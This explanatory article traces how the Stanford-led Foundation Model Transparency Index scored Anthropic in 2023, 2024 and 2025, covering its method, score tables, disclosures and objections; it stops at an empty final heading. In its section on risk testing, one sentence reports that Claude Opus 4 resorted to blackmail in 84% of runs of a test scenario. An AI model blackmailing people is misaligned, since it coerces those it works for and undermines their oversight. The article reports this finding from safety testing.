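# How the Foundation Model Transparency Index has rated Anthropic, 2023 to 2025

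## How the index awards its points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they tell the public about their main AI models. Foundation models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, are large AI models that companies train on broad data and people adapt to many uses. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads the project, with researchers from Princeton, MIT and, for the latest edition, the University of California, Berkeley. The index was published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of six companies included in all three editions, and it scored 36, 51 and 46.

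Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) created the index because they thought AI companies were growing more secretive as their products spread. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, their founding paper, cites OpenAI, which left GPT-4's size, training data and the computing power behind it out of its technical report on the model. They feared a repeat of social media, where companies kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data, and the public learned of the harm afterwards. They borrowed the idea of an index from the social sciences. An index breaks a vague concept into many small questions and adds up the answers, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does for countries. They hoped a public ranking would shame or tempt companies into disclosing more, and would show lawmakers where companies disclosed least.

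In the index, transparency means only public access to information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, distinguish it from openness, which means public access to at least a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model on one's own machines. Releasing the weights satisfies only one of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition. A point also doesn't certify good conduct. Project lead Rishi Bommasani explains in *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch article from Stanford HAI, the institute that houses CRFM, that a company that admits to paying its workers less than a living wage still gets the point for disclosing it. The score therefore doesn't show whether a company's model is safe.

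The index team discloses its ties to the industry it rates. CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, a lead author, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores. None of the 2025 edition's eight authors reports ever having worked for Anthropic. An outside board of five people, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on the index's design, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

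### The questions

Each edition has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about disclosure. Each is worth one point, so a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. The indicators apply to one flagship model per company, which the company or the index team chooses based on the resources that went into it, its capabilities and its effect on society.

The indicators follow a model's life from raw materials to use. Upstream indicators cover what went into building it, model indicators cover the model itself and its release, and downstream indicators cover its use and effects. The 2025 edition divides them like this:

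| Group | Indicators | Topics, with the number of indicators on each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data (20), computing power (9), training methods and code (3), cost and staff organization (2) |
| Model | 30 | Description of the model (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), safeguards added in training (5), release (8) |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), rules for the model's behavior (4), safeguards in use (5), rules for users (5), accountability (3) |

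Every indicator counts the same, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators cover it. Training data is worth 20 points, twice as many as risks and training-stage safeguards combined. A company that discloses nothing about its data can therefore score at most 80, however much it publishes about safety testing.

One indicator in full gives a better idea of the standard. Number 21 in the 2025 edition concerns computing power, and its complete wording appears in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, one of the transparency reports in which the team sets out, indicator by indicator, what a company discloses. The question reads: "Is the amount of compute used in the model's final training run disclosed?" To earn the point, a company has to

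- give the amount in a suitable unit, usually floating-point operations (FLOPs, the elementary sums a computer performs);
- give it to at least one significant figure;
- describe how it measured or estimated the amount;
- count all the stages of training the final model.

The team's example answer, for a fictional company, is 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, measured according to the published guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This requires little precision, since anything between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10^25 rounds to the same figure. But on a plain reading of the condition, a company that gave the number without disclosing its method would not get the point. This indicator excludes failed experiments and trial runs; a separate one covers the total including research and development.

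Other indicators are also all-or-nothing. To score on basic model properties, a company must disclose the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. A company that discloses everything except the size scores zero, the same as one that discloses nothing. The indicator on training hardware requires both the type and number of chips.

### Points for saying no

A company can also earn points by disclosing that it does not do something. For example, it can satisfy the indicator on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, either by describing its scheme or by stating that it has none. At least 18 of the 2025 indicators allow this, including those on outside testing before release, the risk levels that would stop a release, and legal protection for researchers who probe a model in good faith. For the indicator on legal protection, the team's sample answers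 include a statement that the company has no such policy.

A related allowance covers facts that a company does not have or may not share. Many developers rent their computers and may not know how much electricity and water a training run used or how much carbon it emitted. They can still earn the three points for these facts by saying what information they lack and why. A company that is contractually barred from revealing what it pays for licensed data can earn the compensation point by saying so.

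This is consistent with the aim of measuring only disclosure, but it gives an advantage to companies that fill in the questionnaire. They can earn points by saying plainly that they don't have certain policies. A company that doesn't fill it in will probably miss those points, because businesses have little reason to publish lists of the policies they lack.

### From first score to final score

Once the information is in, two members of the index team independently score every indicator for every company. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. They settled the other 138, between ten and eleven per company on average, by discussion. Raw agreement somewhat overstates the consistency of yes-or-no scoring, because two people awarding points at random, at the same rate, would agree at least half the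 time. Even so, 89% suggests that most of the conditions are clear enough to apply.

Each company then enters a response period, in which it sees its first scores and the reasons for them, and can contest them or disclose more. In 2025 companies had one week for an initial reply, and many followed up with long email exchanges and video meetings. Final scores partly reflect this effort. Companies clarified, corrected or extended their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and gained an average of 9.71 points. The largest gain was 19 points. A few of the changes came from the team making its standards more consistent across companies, but the great majority were made in response to something a company had said.

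The team then finalizes the scores, sends each company its finished report for a last check, and publishes the results. For the 2025 index, the team began drafting indicators in January, contacted companies in late April, scored them in July and August, and published the results in December.

### What changed between editions

The procedure above is the one used in 2025. The two earlier editions had the same basic structure but differed in where the information came from. The 2025 edition also replaced most of the questions.

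| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | The team's search of public sources | Reports by the companies | 7 reports by companies, 6 by the team |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 derived from older ones, 9 unchanged |
| Upstream / model / downstream | 32 / 33 / 35 | 32 / 33 / 35 | 34 / 30 / 36 |
| Time for companies to respond | Two weeks | Several weeks | One week for a first reply, then further exchanges |
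| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |

In 2023 the team gathered all the information itself by searching company websites and running a set of reproducible Google searches for each company. Klyman argued in Stanford HAI's launch article that if a rigorous search could not find a piece of information, the company had not been transparent about it. All ten companies replied when they saw their scores, and eight contested some of them.

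The second edition came seven months later. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators and the thresholds for a point, but asked companies to write the reports. They reasoned that a company knows its own model best and has a strong motive to make its case, so its report would miss less than a web search and leave the scorers less to guess. This also saved the team a great deal of work. Of the 19 companies they approached, 14 agreed.

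After the switch, a company could include information in its report that it had never published before, and the new disclosure counted because the team made the reports public. Companies did this for 16.6 indicators on average, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that much of the 21-point rise in the average score came from these new disclosures. While the 2023 scores measured what a diligent outsider could find, the 2024 scores also measured a company's willingness to answer when asked.

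In 2025 the team approached 23 companies, and only seven (30%) agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team judged six of the companies without reports, including Anthropic, too important to leave out, and compiled reports for them from their websites, technical papers, model documentation and regulatory filings. Only official sources counted, so a fact uncovered by a newspaper earned a company no points. These six companies also received their initial scores and could respond to them, which gave them a later and more limited chance to add information.

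For the team-prepared reports, the researchers also used an AI agent, a program that searches and reads documents by itself, which they built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the humans had found on eight. It also returned a good deal of material that only looked relevant. Team members checked everything it found, and humans alone decided the published scores.

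Most of the new questions were harder. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to say which capabilities it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. A claim that outsiders can reproduce a safety test must now be backed by open-source code and the prompts. The team also relaxed some requirements. After two editions in which companies had disclosed nothing on some topics, it asked for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them, and it introduced the allowance for facts that only a supplier holds. Many of the additions follow changes in the industry, such as the use of AI-generated training data. Others are about the company more than the model, and cover its organization chart, its plans for future models, and who reviews a model before release.

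Wan and colleagues name four possible causes for the fall in the average from 58 to 41: new indicators, a different set of companies, a different way of reporting, and real changes in what companies disclose. The averages alone do not show how much each one contributed.

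## Anthropic's scores in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic scored 36 in October 2023 and 51 in May 2024, but its rank fell from sixth of ten companies to tenth of fourteen. These two editions are the easiest to compare because they used the same questions, although in 2024 the companies supplied the answers themselves. The table lists every score Bommasani and colleagues published in the two editions, ordered by 2024 result.

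| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 53 | 85 | +32 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Aleph Alpha | – | 75 | |
| IBM | – | 64 | |
| Microsoft | – | 62 | |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | +11 |
| Writer | – | 56 | |
| Mistral | – | 55 | |
| **Anthropic** | **36** | **51** | **+15** |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | +29 |
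| Adept | – | 33 | |
| Cohere | 34 | – | |
| Inflection | 21 | – | |

Hugging Face shares its 2024 score with the software company ServiceNow and the research project BigCode, its partners on the model in question.

### 2023: Claude 2

The index team scored Anthropic on Claude 2, its flagship model at the time, and gave it 36 points, one below the average. The top score, Meta's, was only 54, and Fortune (2023) wrote that everyone had failed.

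Anthropic earned 5 of the 32 upstream points, 15 of the 33 model points and 16 of the 35 downstream points. The averages were 7.2, 14.1 and 15.7, so Anthropic was below average only in the upstream group, which covers what goes into building a model. Overall, it scored 18 points below Meta, which lets people download its models. Half of that gap came from the upstream group, where Meta earned 14 points.

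The indicator tables from Bommasani and colleagues show seven topics on which Anthropic earned nothing:

- training data (10 indicators)
- computing power (7)
- the model's impact on society (7)
- outside access to the training data (2)
- steps to protect privacy and copyright in the data (2)
- tests of trustworthiness, such as how often the model makes things up (2)
- the time and computing power the model needs to produce an answer (2)

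Together these make up 32 indicators, half of the 64 that Anthropic missed. No company earned points for disclosing who created its training data, how that data was licensed, or which industries and countries its model affected. But other companies did earn some of the points that Anthropic missed. Seven companies, including Anthropic, earned at least one upstream point, and all of them except Anthropic earned the point for describing how they curated their data. Eight companies earned one of the seven impact points, while Anthropic and Amazon earned none.

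Anthropic did better on capabilities, where it earned four of the five points, training methods, where it earned three of the four, and usage policy, where it earned three of the five. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies that made clear how their models should respond when a user breaks the rules. Only Anthropic and Hugging Face scored for disclosing the wages of their data workers, the people who write and label training examples.

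Anthropic could have earned several of the missing points with little effort. Seven companies published a log of changes to their models and five published a policy for retiring old ones, but the team judged that Anthropic had done neither adequately. Anthropic also missed the point awarded for telling users that they are talking to an AI system, because the only sign the team found in the interface was the text "Message Claude".

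Timing may have slightly lowered Anthropic's score. The team counted only information public by September 15, 2023 (Stanford CRFM, 2023). After that date, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development and release of stronger models to safety measures. The policy is relevant to the indicator on how a company decides whether to release a model, but it would have added at most a point or so.

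OpenAI scored 48 points and got the same result as Anthropic on 80 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI scored on 16 of the other 20, and Anthropic scored on the remaining four: data workers' wages, the instructions given to those workers, the model's architecture and the software it depends on. OpenAI's 16 covered a wide range of topics, from filtering harmful data to letting users appeal against a ban.

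Anthropic was one of eight companies that contested some of their scores. On average, each challenged 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points, so the response period changed scores far less than it did in 2025. The team kept the correspondence private. It invited companies to publish a response, but Anthropic seems to have made no public statement about its 2023 or 2024 score.

### 2024: Claude 3

For the second edition, Anthropic chose Claude 3 as its flagship model and wrote its own transparency report. The companies submitted their reports in February 2024, received initial scores in March and discussed them with the index team in April. Anthropic then approved the final version of its report for publication. The reports also identify useful disclosures that did not earn a point. The team thanked three Anthropic employees, including co-founder Jack Clark, for engaging with it, and noted that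 the thanks did not imply endorsement.

The result put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI and Google, both of which had beaten it in 2023. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a later version of the second edition's paper, break down the change for each company by topic. Converted from percentages into points, Anthropic's results look like this:

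| Topic | Points available | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Data workers | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Computing power | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Training methods | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Basic facts about the model | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Access to the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Capabilities | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Risks | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Distribution | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Usage policy | 5 | 3 | 5 |
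| User feedback | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten smaller topics | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| **Total** | **100** | **36** | **51** |

The risks category made the biggest difference to Anthropic's score. Anthropic earned six of the category's seven points, more than any company except Hugging Face and its partners. It must have gained at least four of the five risk indicators it had missed in 2023. A company earns these by demonstrating risks with examples, testing for unintended harm such as bias and for deliberate misuse such as disinformation, and describing both kinds of test well enough for outsiders to repeat them. In 2024, only five of the 14 companies earned the point for testing for unintended harm, and only four for testing for misuse.

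Most of the other gains can also be worked out from the 2023 tables. Anthropic gained the one point it had missed on capabilities, for evaluation by a third party, and the two it had missed on usage policy, for explaining its enforcement decisions to users and for letting them appeal. On distribution, it gained at least two of the three points it had missed, which covered how it decides on releases, whether machine-generated text can be detected, and the model's license. The new point on access was almost certainly for explaining how outsiders can apply to use the model, since the only other access point it had missed requires full access to the model, which Anthropic doesn't offer.

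Anthropic also lost one point on basic facts about the model and one on data workers. The data worker point was probably the one for wages, because Stability AI was the only company in 2024 that disclosed both its use of outside data workers and their pay.

### New and old information

Part of Anthropic's gain may have come from information it released for the index. All 14 companies released such information, which raised the average score by 14.2 points.

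It is less clear how much of Anthropic's score came from new information. Bommasani and colleagues name three companies, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, for which new information made up about half of the score. Anthropic isn't one of them, so its share was probably smaller. But half of its 51 points would be more than 25, so even a smaller share could in principle account for the whole 15-point gain. The 14 companies made 24 new disclosures about usage policies but only 11 about risks, so it is less likely that all of Anthropic's new risk points came from information it released for the index.

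Anthropic's switch from Claude 2 to Claude 3 may also have affected its score, since a new model comes with new documentation. But switching models doesn't seem to have helped companies in general. The five companies that switched to a new flagship model gained 19 points on average, and so did the three that kept their old one, although AI21 Labs' 50-point gain accounts for most of the second average.

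### Why the rank fell

The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, four more than Anthropic. Very large gains by AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon raised that average. Anthropic's gain was the fourth largest, and the other four companies gained between 1 and 11 points. Among these eight, Anthropic rose from sixth to fifth.

OpenAI gained the least. It was scored on GPT-4 both times and changed only one answer, about detecting text written by its model. It earned the point by explaining that it had withdrawn its detection tool for being inaccurate, which implied that it had no way to detect such text. OpenAI went from 12 points ahead of Anthropic to two points behind, mostly because Anthropic disclosed more.

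Anthropic's overall rank fell because the companies in the index changed. Five of the six newcomers (Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Writer and Mistral) scored higher than Anthropic, and AI21 Labs overtook it. Cohere and Inflection, which had both ranked below Anthropic in 2023, declined to take part. Anthropic passed OpenAI and Google, but this made up for only two of the six places it lost.

The companies that passed Anthropic disclosed much more about how they built their models. AI21 Labs earned no points in 2023 for this part of the index, called "upstream". Seven months later, it earned six of the seven points on computing power and six of the ten on training data. Writer disclosed that training its model took 8.2 × 10^23 FLOPs and caused 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. Aleph Alpha stated that all its data workers were its own employees in Germany, protected by German labor law.

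Anthropic earned between 6 and 8 points on the upstream indicators in 2024, up from 5 in 2023, while the average company's score rose from about 7 to nearly 15. On the other 68 indicators, Anthropic scored at least 43, which was about average, so its seven-point shortfall against the 2024 average came entirely from the upstream indicators.

Microsoft and Mistral, which both scored higher than Anthropic, had an easier task on one topic, however. They received all seven points on data workers because they reported using none from outside their own organizations, while Anthropic received one point. Without that topic, Anthropic would have finished two points ahead of Mistral instead of four behind.

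Companies also chose which model to submit. Microsoft picked Phi-2 and Mistral picked Mistral 7B, both small models that anyone can download, while Anthropic submitted its latest Claude. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could raise its score by submitting its most transparent model, and that they could not check whether the model submitted as a flagship was the company's most significant. OpenAI and Google, whose flagships were closer rivals to Claude, scored within four points of Anthropic.

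## Anthropic's score in 2025, indicator by indicator

Anthropic scored 46 in December 2025, about five points above the average, and came fourth of thirteen companies. The index team scored it on Claude 4, which Anthropic had released that May.

| Rank | Company | Flagship model | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| 2 | Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
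| 3 | AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| **4** | **Anthropic** | **Claude 4** | **Index team** | **46** |
| 5 | Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| 6 | Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| 7 | OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| 8 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 |
| 9 | Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| 10 | Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 |
| 11 | Mistral | Medium 3 | Index team | 18 |
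| 12= | Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 |
| 12= | xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 |

Anthropic's 100 scores in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which also gives the scorers' reasons, add up to 46. One passage in the paper by Wan and colleagues gives the total as 43, but this is a misprint.

Anthropic led the middle group, five points ahead of Google, but was well below the top three, finishing 20 points behind AI21 Labs. It did not write its own report, but it took part in the response period, and many of its comments appear in the final version. It outscored four of the seven companies that did write reports. Of the other five companies that did not write one, DeepSeek scored highest, with 32.

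### Where the points came from

Anthropic earned 3 of the 34 upstream points, 17 of the 30 model points and 26 of the 36 downstream points. The averages across companies were 9.2, 13.8 and 17.8. The table breaks the scores down by topic and includes OpenAI for comparison. The OpenAI figures and the averages are converted from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published.

| Topic | Points available | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average |
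|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired training data | 12 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Size and contents of the training data | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Computing power | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Data processing, training methods, cost and staff | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Description of the model | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Access to the model | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Risks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
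| Safeguards added in training | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Release | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Usage data | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Impact | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Rules for the model's behavior | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Safeguards in use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Rules for users | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Accountability | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **46** | **35** | **40.7** |

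Most of the gap between Anthropic and the companies just above it comes from the upstream indicators. On the other 66 indicators, Anthropic earned 43 points, while AI21 Labs and Writer each earned between 45 and 49. IBM was well ahead on these too, with 61.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points for its usage policy. The points cover who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the rules, how often it enforces them, and whether they differ between regions. For the point on how often it enforces the rules, Anthropic reported that it had banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans (about 3% of those appealed).

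Anthropic also earned all four points for the rules that govern Claude's behavior. Only IBM and AI21 Labs did the same. Anthropic publishes the principles it trains Claude on and the character traits it aims for. It also publishes the full system prompt, the instructions that Claude receives before a conversation in Anthropic's own app. The fourth point was for letting users see the model's reasoning, which Claude 4 shows in full about 95% of the time and otherwise summarizes.

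Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Anthropic's results are in the Claude 4 system card, and the topics include biological weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, bias and deception. In one test scenario, Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two Claude 4 models, resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs.

Even fewer companies showed whether their safeguards worked. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned this point by comparing test results with and without the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, repeated its biology-related test prompts with its new safeguards on, and the safeguards blocked every harmful response. The scorers gave Anthropic the point even though they noted that it had made such comparisons for most but not all of its safeguards, with gaps that included chemical and nuclear risks.

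The usage data came largely from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. It sorts conversations by task and lists the 30 countries with the largest shares of use. Anthropic earned two points for this data and a third for listing the channels it distributes Claude through. Wan and colleagues call the company a leader on this topic, though Writer and IBM scored higher. Anthropic gave no figure for total use.

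Anthropic earned several other points for much less. It scored for acknowledging that it doesn't watermark Claude's text, and for a legal promise to security researchers that excludes people who test the model itself. It earned the point for assessing the model's benefits with a case study of one customer, an education company that reported better learning results. For whistleblower protection, the scorers cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which says the company "will also establish a policy governing noncompliance reporting". The document describes the protections, but as something Anthropic promises to create. These points suggest that the scorers were fairly generous when a document addressed most of a question.

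### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's three upstream points all concern training data. It earned them by describing how it acquires data, naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it, and showing how it tells users that it may train on their conversations. It didn't disclose the size of its training data, the mix of languages and subjects, or the main sources. IBM, Writer, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed the size. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

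Anthropic earned none of the nine points on computing power, and neither did OpenAI, Mistral or Midjourney. Google, Amazon and xAI earned one each. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used. Wan and colleagues observe that companies were most secretive about the models that outside estimates suggest used the most computing power. Anthropic's zero was therefore normal for a company building the most advanced models.

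Only the same two companies disclosed what their models cost. IBM estimated $10 million and Writer $7–8 million. Anthropic gave no figure and said the information was proprietary, as it did for most of the other upstream indicators on which it scored zero.

Anthropic may have passed up some points that it could have earned without disclosing any figures. It rents computers from Google and Amazon, so it might have earned the three points for energy, carbon and water under the allowance for facts that only a supplier holds. Instead, it called all three figures proprietary. Stanford CRFM notes that Anthropic missed the point on payments for licensed data because it didn't say that its contracts prohibited disclosure. These allowances would have helped only if the explanations were true, and Anthropic may well know its energy use.

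Anthropic missed ten downstream points, five of them on impact. It wouldn't disclose its number of monthly users, the split between consumers and businesses, its largest business customers or its largest government contracts. It published more than 50 customer case studies but didn't say which customers' products were the most used.

### Near misses

On about 20 of the 54 indicators it missed, Anthropic had published relevant information that did not meet the conditions. The four cases below were among the closest to meeting them.

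**Compute provider.** Nine of the thirteen companies earned this point, more than for any other upstream indicator, but Anthropic did not. A company that uses several suppliers must make a reasonable effort to describe how the work is divided. Anthropic had announced that it used Google Cloud to train its systems and had named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner. The scorers couldn't tell which had supplied the computers for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic said the split was confidential. The point was easier to earn for seven of the nine, including Google and Amazon, because they train on their own machines.

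**Outside testing before release.** Anthropic named many of the organizations that had tested Claude 4, including Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research, Deloitte, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the American and British government AI institutes. It lost the point because it hadn't disclosed the terms, including what control it had over the results and whether any money changed hands. These terms matter because a tester that needs the company's permission to publish is less independent. The published percentages imply that only IBM and Writer earned this point. Anthropic earned the next one for naming the parties it contracts to evaluate risks.

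**Data deletion.** Anthropic tells users that a deleted conversation disappears from their history immediately and from its storage systems within 30 days. The indicator also covers what happens to training data. The scorers found it unclear how quickly a deletion would affect the model, for instance whether Anthropic would remove the conversation from the data for a model already in training. Anthropic trains on conversations from users who allow it, and deleting a stored copy doesn't undo training that has already happened.

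**Bug bounty.** Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and it told the index team that the program covered Claude Opus 4. It didn't score the point because the program's terms weren't public. To score, a company has to publish which flaws count, which don't, how to report them and what the rewards are.

Anthropic ran a bounty and used outside testers, but it earned neither point because it disclosed only part of what it did. If it had done neither, it could have earned both points by saying so.

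Other near misses followed a similar pattern:

| Indicator | What Anthropic disclosed | What the scorers found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for data workers | Standards for their wellbeing | Pay |
| Data processing methods | Removal of duplicates, and classification | A complete list |
| Basic facts about the model | The types of input and output | Size, components and architecture |
| Special access | Early access for two government institutes and some customers | The number of users |
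| Misuse incidents | Reports on malicious uses of Claude | A policy on when it publishes such reports |
| User feedback | Ways to send feedback | A summary of what users said |

The scorers rejected the list of data processing methods partly because Anthropic had introduced it with the word "including", which left open whether there were others.

If Anthropic had met the four indicators it came closest to meeting, its score would have risen to 50 and it would still have placed fourth. It needed 20 more points than it received to match AI21 Labs.

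### The comparison with OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Both earned the point on 33 and missed it on 52. Anthropic earned 13 of the other 15 points and OpenAI earned two, which accounts for the 11-point gap. In 2023, under the earlier indicators, most of the differences favored OpenAI.

Anthropic's 13 points were spread over these topics:

- training data (2): how it acquires data, and how it tells users that it may train on their conversations
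- the model and access to it (3): whether Claude is derived from another model, how researchers can get free use of it, and which agent protocols it supports
- release (1)
- usage data (3): the distribution channels, what people use Claude for, and where they live
- impact (1)
- rules for the model's behavior (1)
- usage policy (2)

Some of these differences are small. Anthropic earned the point on agent protocols, which are standards that let AI agents connect to other software, for supporting the Model Context Protocol, which it created. It earned the point on derivation by stating that it develops Claude independently of other leading models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI, which prepared its own report, answered neither question, though a sentence on each might have been enough to earn the points.

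Anthropic's point for researcher access looks like a close call. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and says it favors work on AI safety and alignment, which the scorers accepted as sufficient. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 of free use and reviews applications every three months, but the scorers decided that it hadn't disclosed its selection criteria or its policy on timing. Anthropic's criteria were clearer, but both companies had said when they review applications.

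The three points for usage data are a more substantial advantage. Anthropic published detailed information about what people do with Claude and where they live, and OpenAI earned no points for either.

Anthropic matched or beat OpenAI on every indicator except two, those for a bug bounty and a data deletion policy, and it narrowly missed both points. The index doesn't cover every subject, though. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI published significantly more about how its models affect users' mental health, for which there was no indicator.

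### Since the 2025 edition

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* lists the paper by Wan and colleagues under 2026, but that paper covers the 2025 edition. Anthropic's latest score is therefore based on what the company had disclosed about Claude 4 by the fall of 2025.

The EU's AI Act could raise some of the zeros on training data, because it requires developers of foundation models to publish a summary of the data they train on. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, while Wan and colleagues were still scoring, and penalties began a year later. The team had matched its data questions to the categories in the EU's template for these summaries, and expected scores to rise from 2026 onwards as a result.

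Anthropic is most likely to gain points on how it acquires data, where it missed nine, several of which depend on disclosing the main sources of each type. A summary would not automatically earn them, since the index requires the five largest sources by volume. Anthropic has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which Bommasani helped write as a guide to complying with the Act. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation they prepare under it, but doesn't require it. The Act itself requires companies to publish little else, so it puts no comparable pressure on Anthropic to disclose its computing power or costs.

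## Anthropic's objections and the criticisms of the method

Anthropic objected in comments to the scorers, which Stanford CRFM published in the company's 2025 transparency report. The most detailed outside critique dates from October 2023, when EleutherAI, a research group that builds open AI models, published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Its four authors disclosed as an interest that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, the model the index team used to score Hugging Face, or belonged to institutions that had. Anthropic and EleutherAI share some complaints, but Anthropic also objected that some questions go too far or serve no purpose, whereas EleutherAI argued that companies could score well without revealing what matters.

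### Secrecy

For 27 of the 54 indicators it missed, Anthropic said the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Of these, 22 are upstream indicators. The reason is plausible for the mix of subjects in the training data, or for how Anthropic divides its computing power between teams. It may even hold for energy and water use, since a rival could use those figures to estimate the size of the training run. But Anthropic gave the same reason when asked whether any outside party has access to the training data, and it is hard to see how knowing that would help a competitor.

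IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so a company can disclose all of this and stay in business. Wan and colleagues argue that competition and copyright lawsuits may explain why companies disclose little on average, but not why they differ so much. They conclude that much of the difference is a matter of choice. IBM is a weak comparison for Anthropic, though. Its model cost about $10 million to build, so knowing how it was built is probably worth much less to rivals than knowing how Claude was built. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask how a supplier built its model.

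DeepSeek and Meta are better comparisons. DeepSeek disclosed how long it trained R1, on what hardware, who supplied the computers and how it divided them between teams. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip-hours and emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide, before counting its purchases of clean energy. Both companies release their models' weights, so they have less to protect. Still, their disclosures suggest Anthropic could have disclosed something about its computing power without giving away its methods.

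Lawsuits may be another reason for Anthropic's silence about its training data. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. In its comments to the scorers, Anthropic cited only competition and intellectual property, so it is unclear how much legal risk mattered.

Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30 indicators, slightly more than Anthropic's 27, but it often gave a reason specific to the indicator. It said that details of its data sources could help attackers plant harmful material in them, and that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. On computing power, it argued that competitors could combine the figure with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of the data to reconstruct Google's approach. This is a stronger reason to avoid publishing all four together than to withhold computing power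 alone, which the indicator asks for only to one significant figure. The index gives no points for reasons, so Google's zeros count the same as Anthropic's, but outsiders can examine the reasons Google gave.

In a few cases Anthropic cited security instead. It said publishing an organization chart could endanger employees who work on sensitive parts of the model. This argument is not very convincing, because the team's sample answer contains only job titles and headcounts, and AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer all disclosed their charts.

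Anthropic had a much better case on risk tests. Only IBM earned the point for reproducibility, which requires a company to publish the code and prompts for all of its risk tests. Anthropic uses some public tests but keeps others private because they contain dangerous information and because published questions could end up in training data and spoil the test. A company that tests whether its model can help build biological weapons can't safely meet this condition, so the indicator favors companies that run only public tests. The indicator on outside access to training data lets a company withhold narrow parts of the data if it justifies doing so, and a similar exception for dangerous test material would answer Anthropic's objection.

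Wan and colleagues answer security objections in general by noting that Anthropic and Google both described how they protect their model weights from theft. This shows that companies can outline their defenses without much risk, but not that they could publish a list of weapons-related prompts as safely.

### Partial credit and overlap

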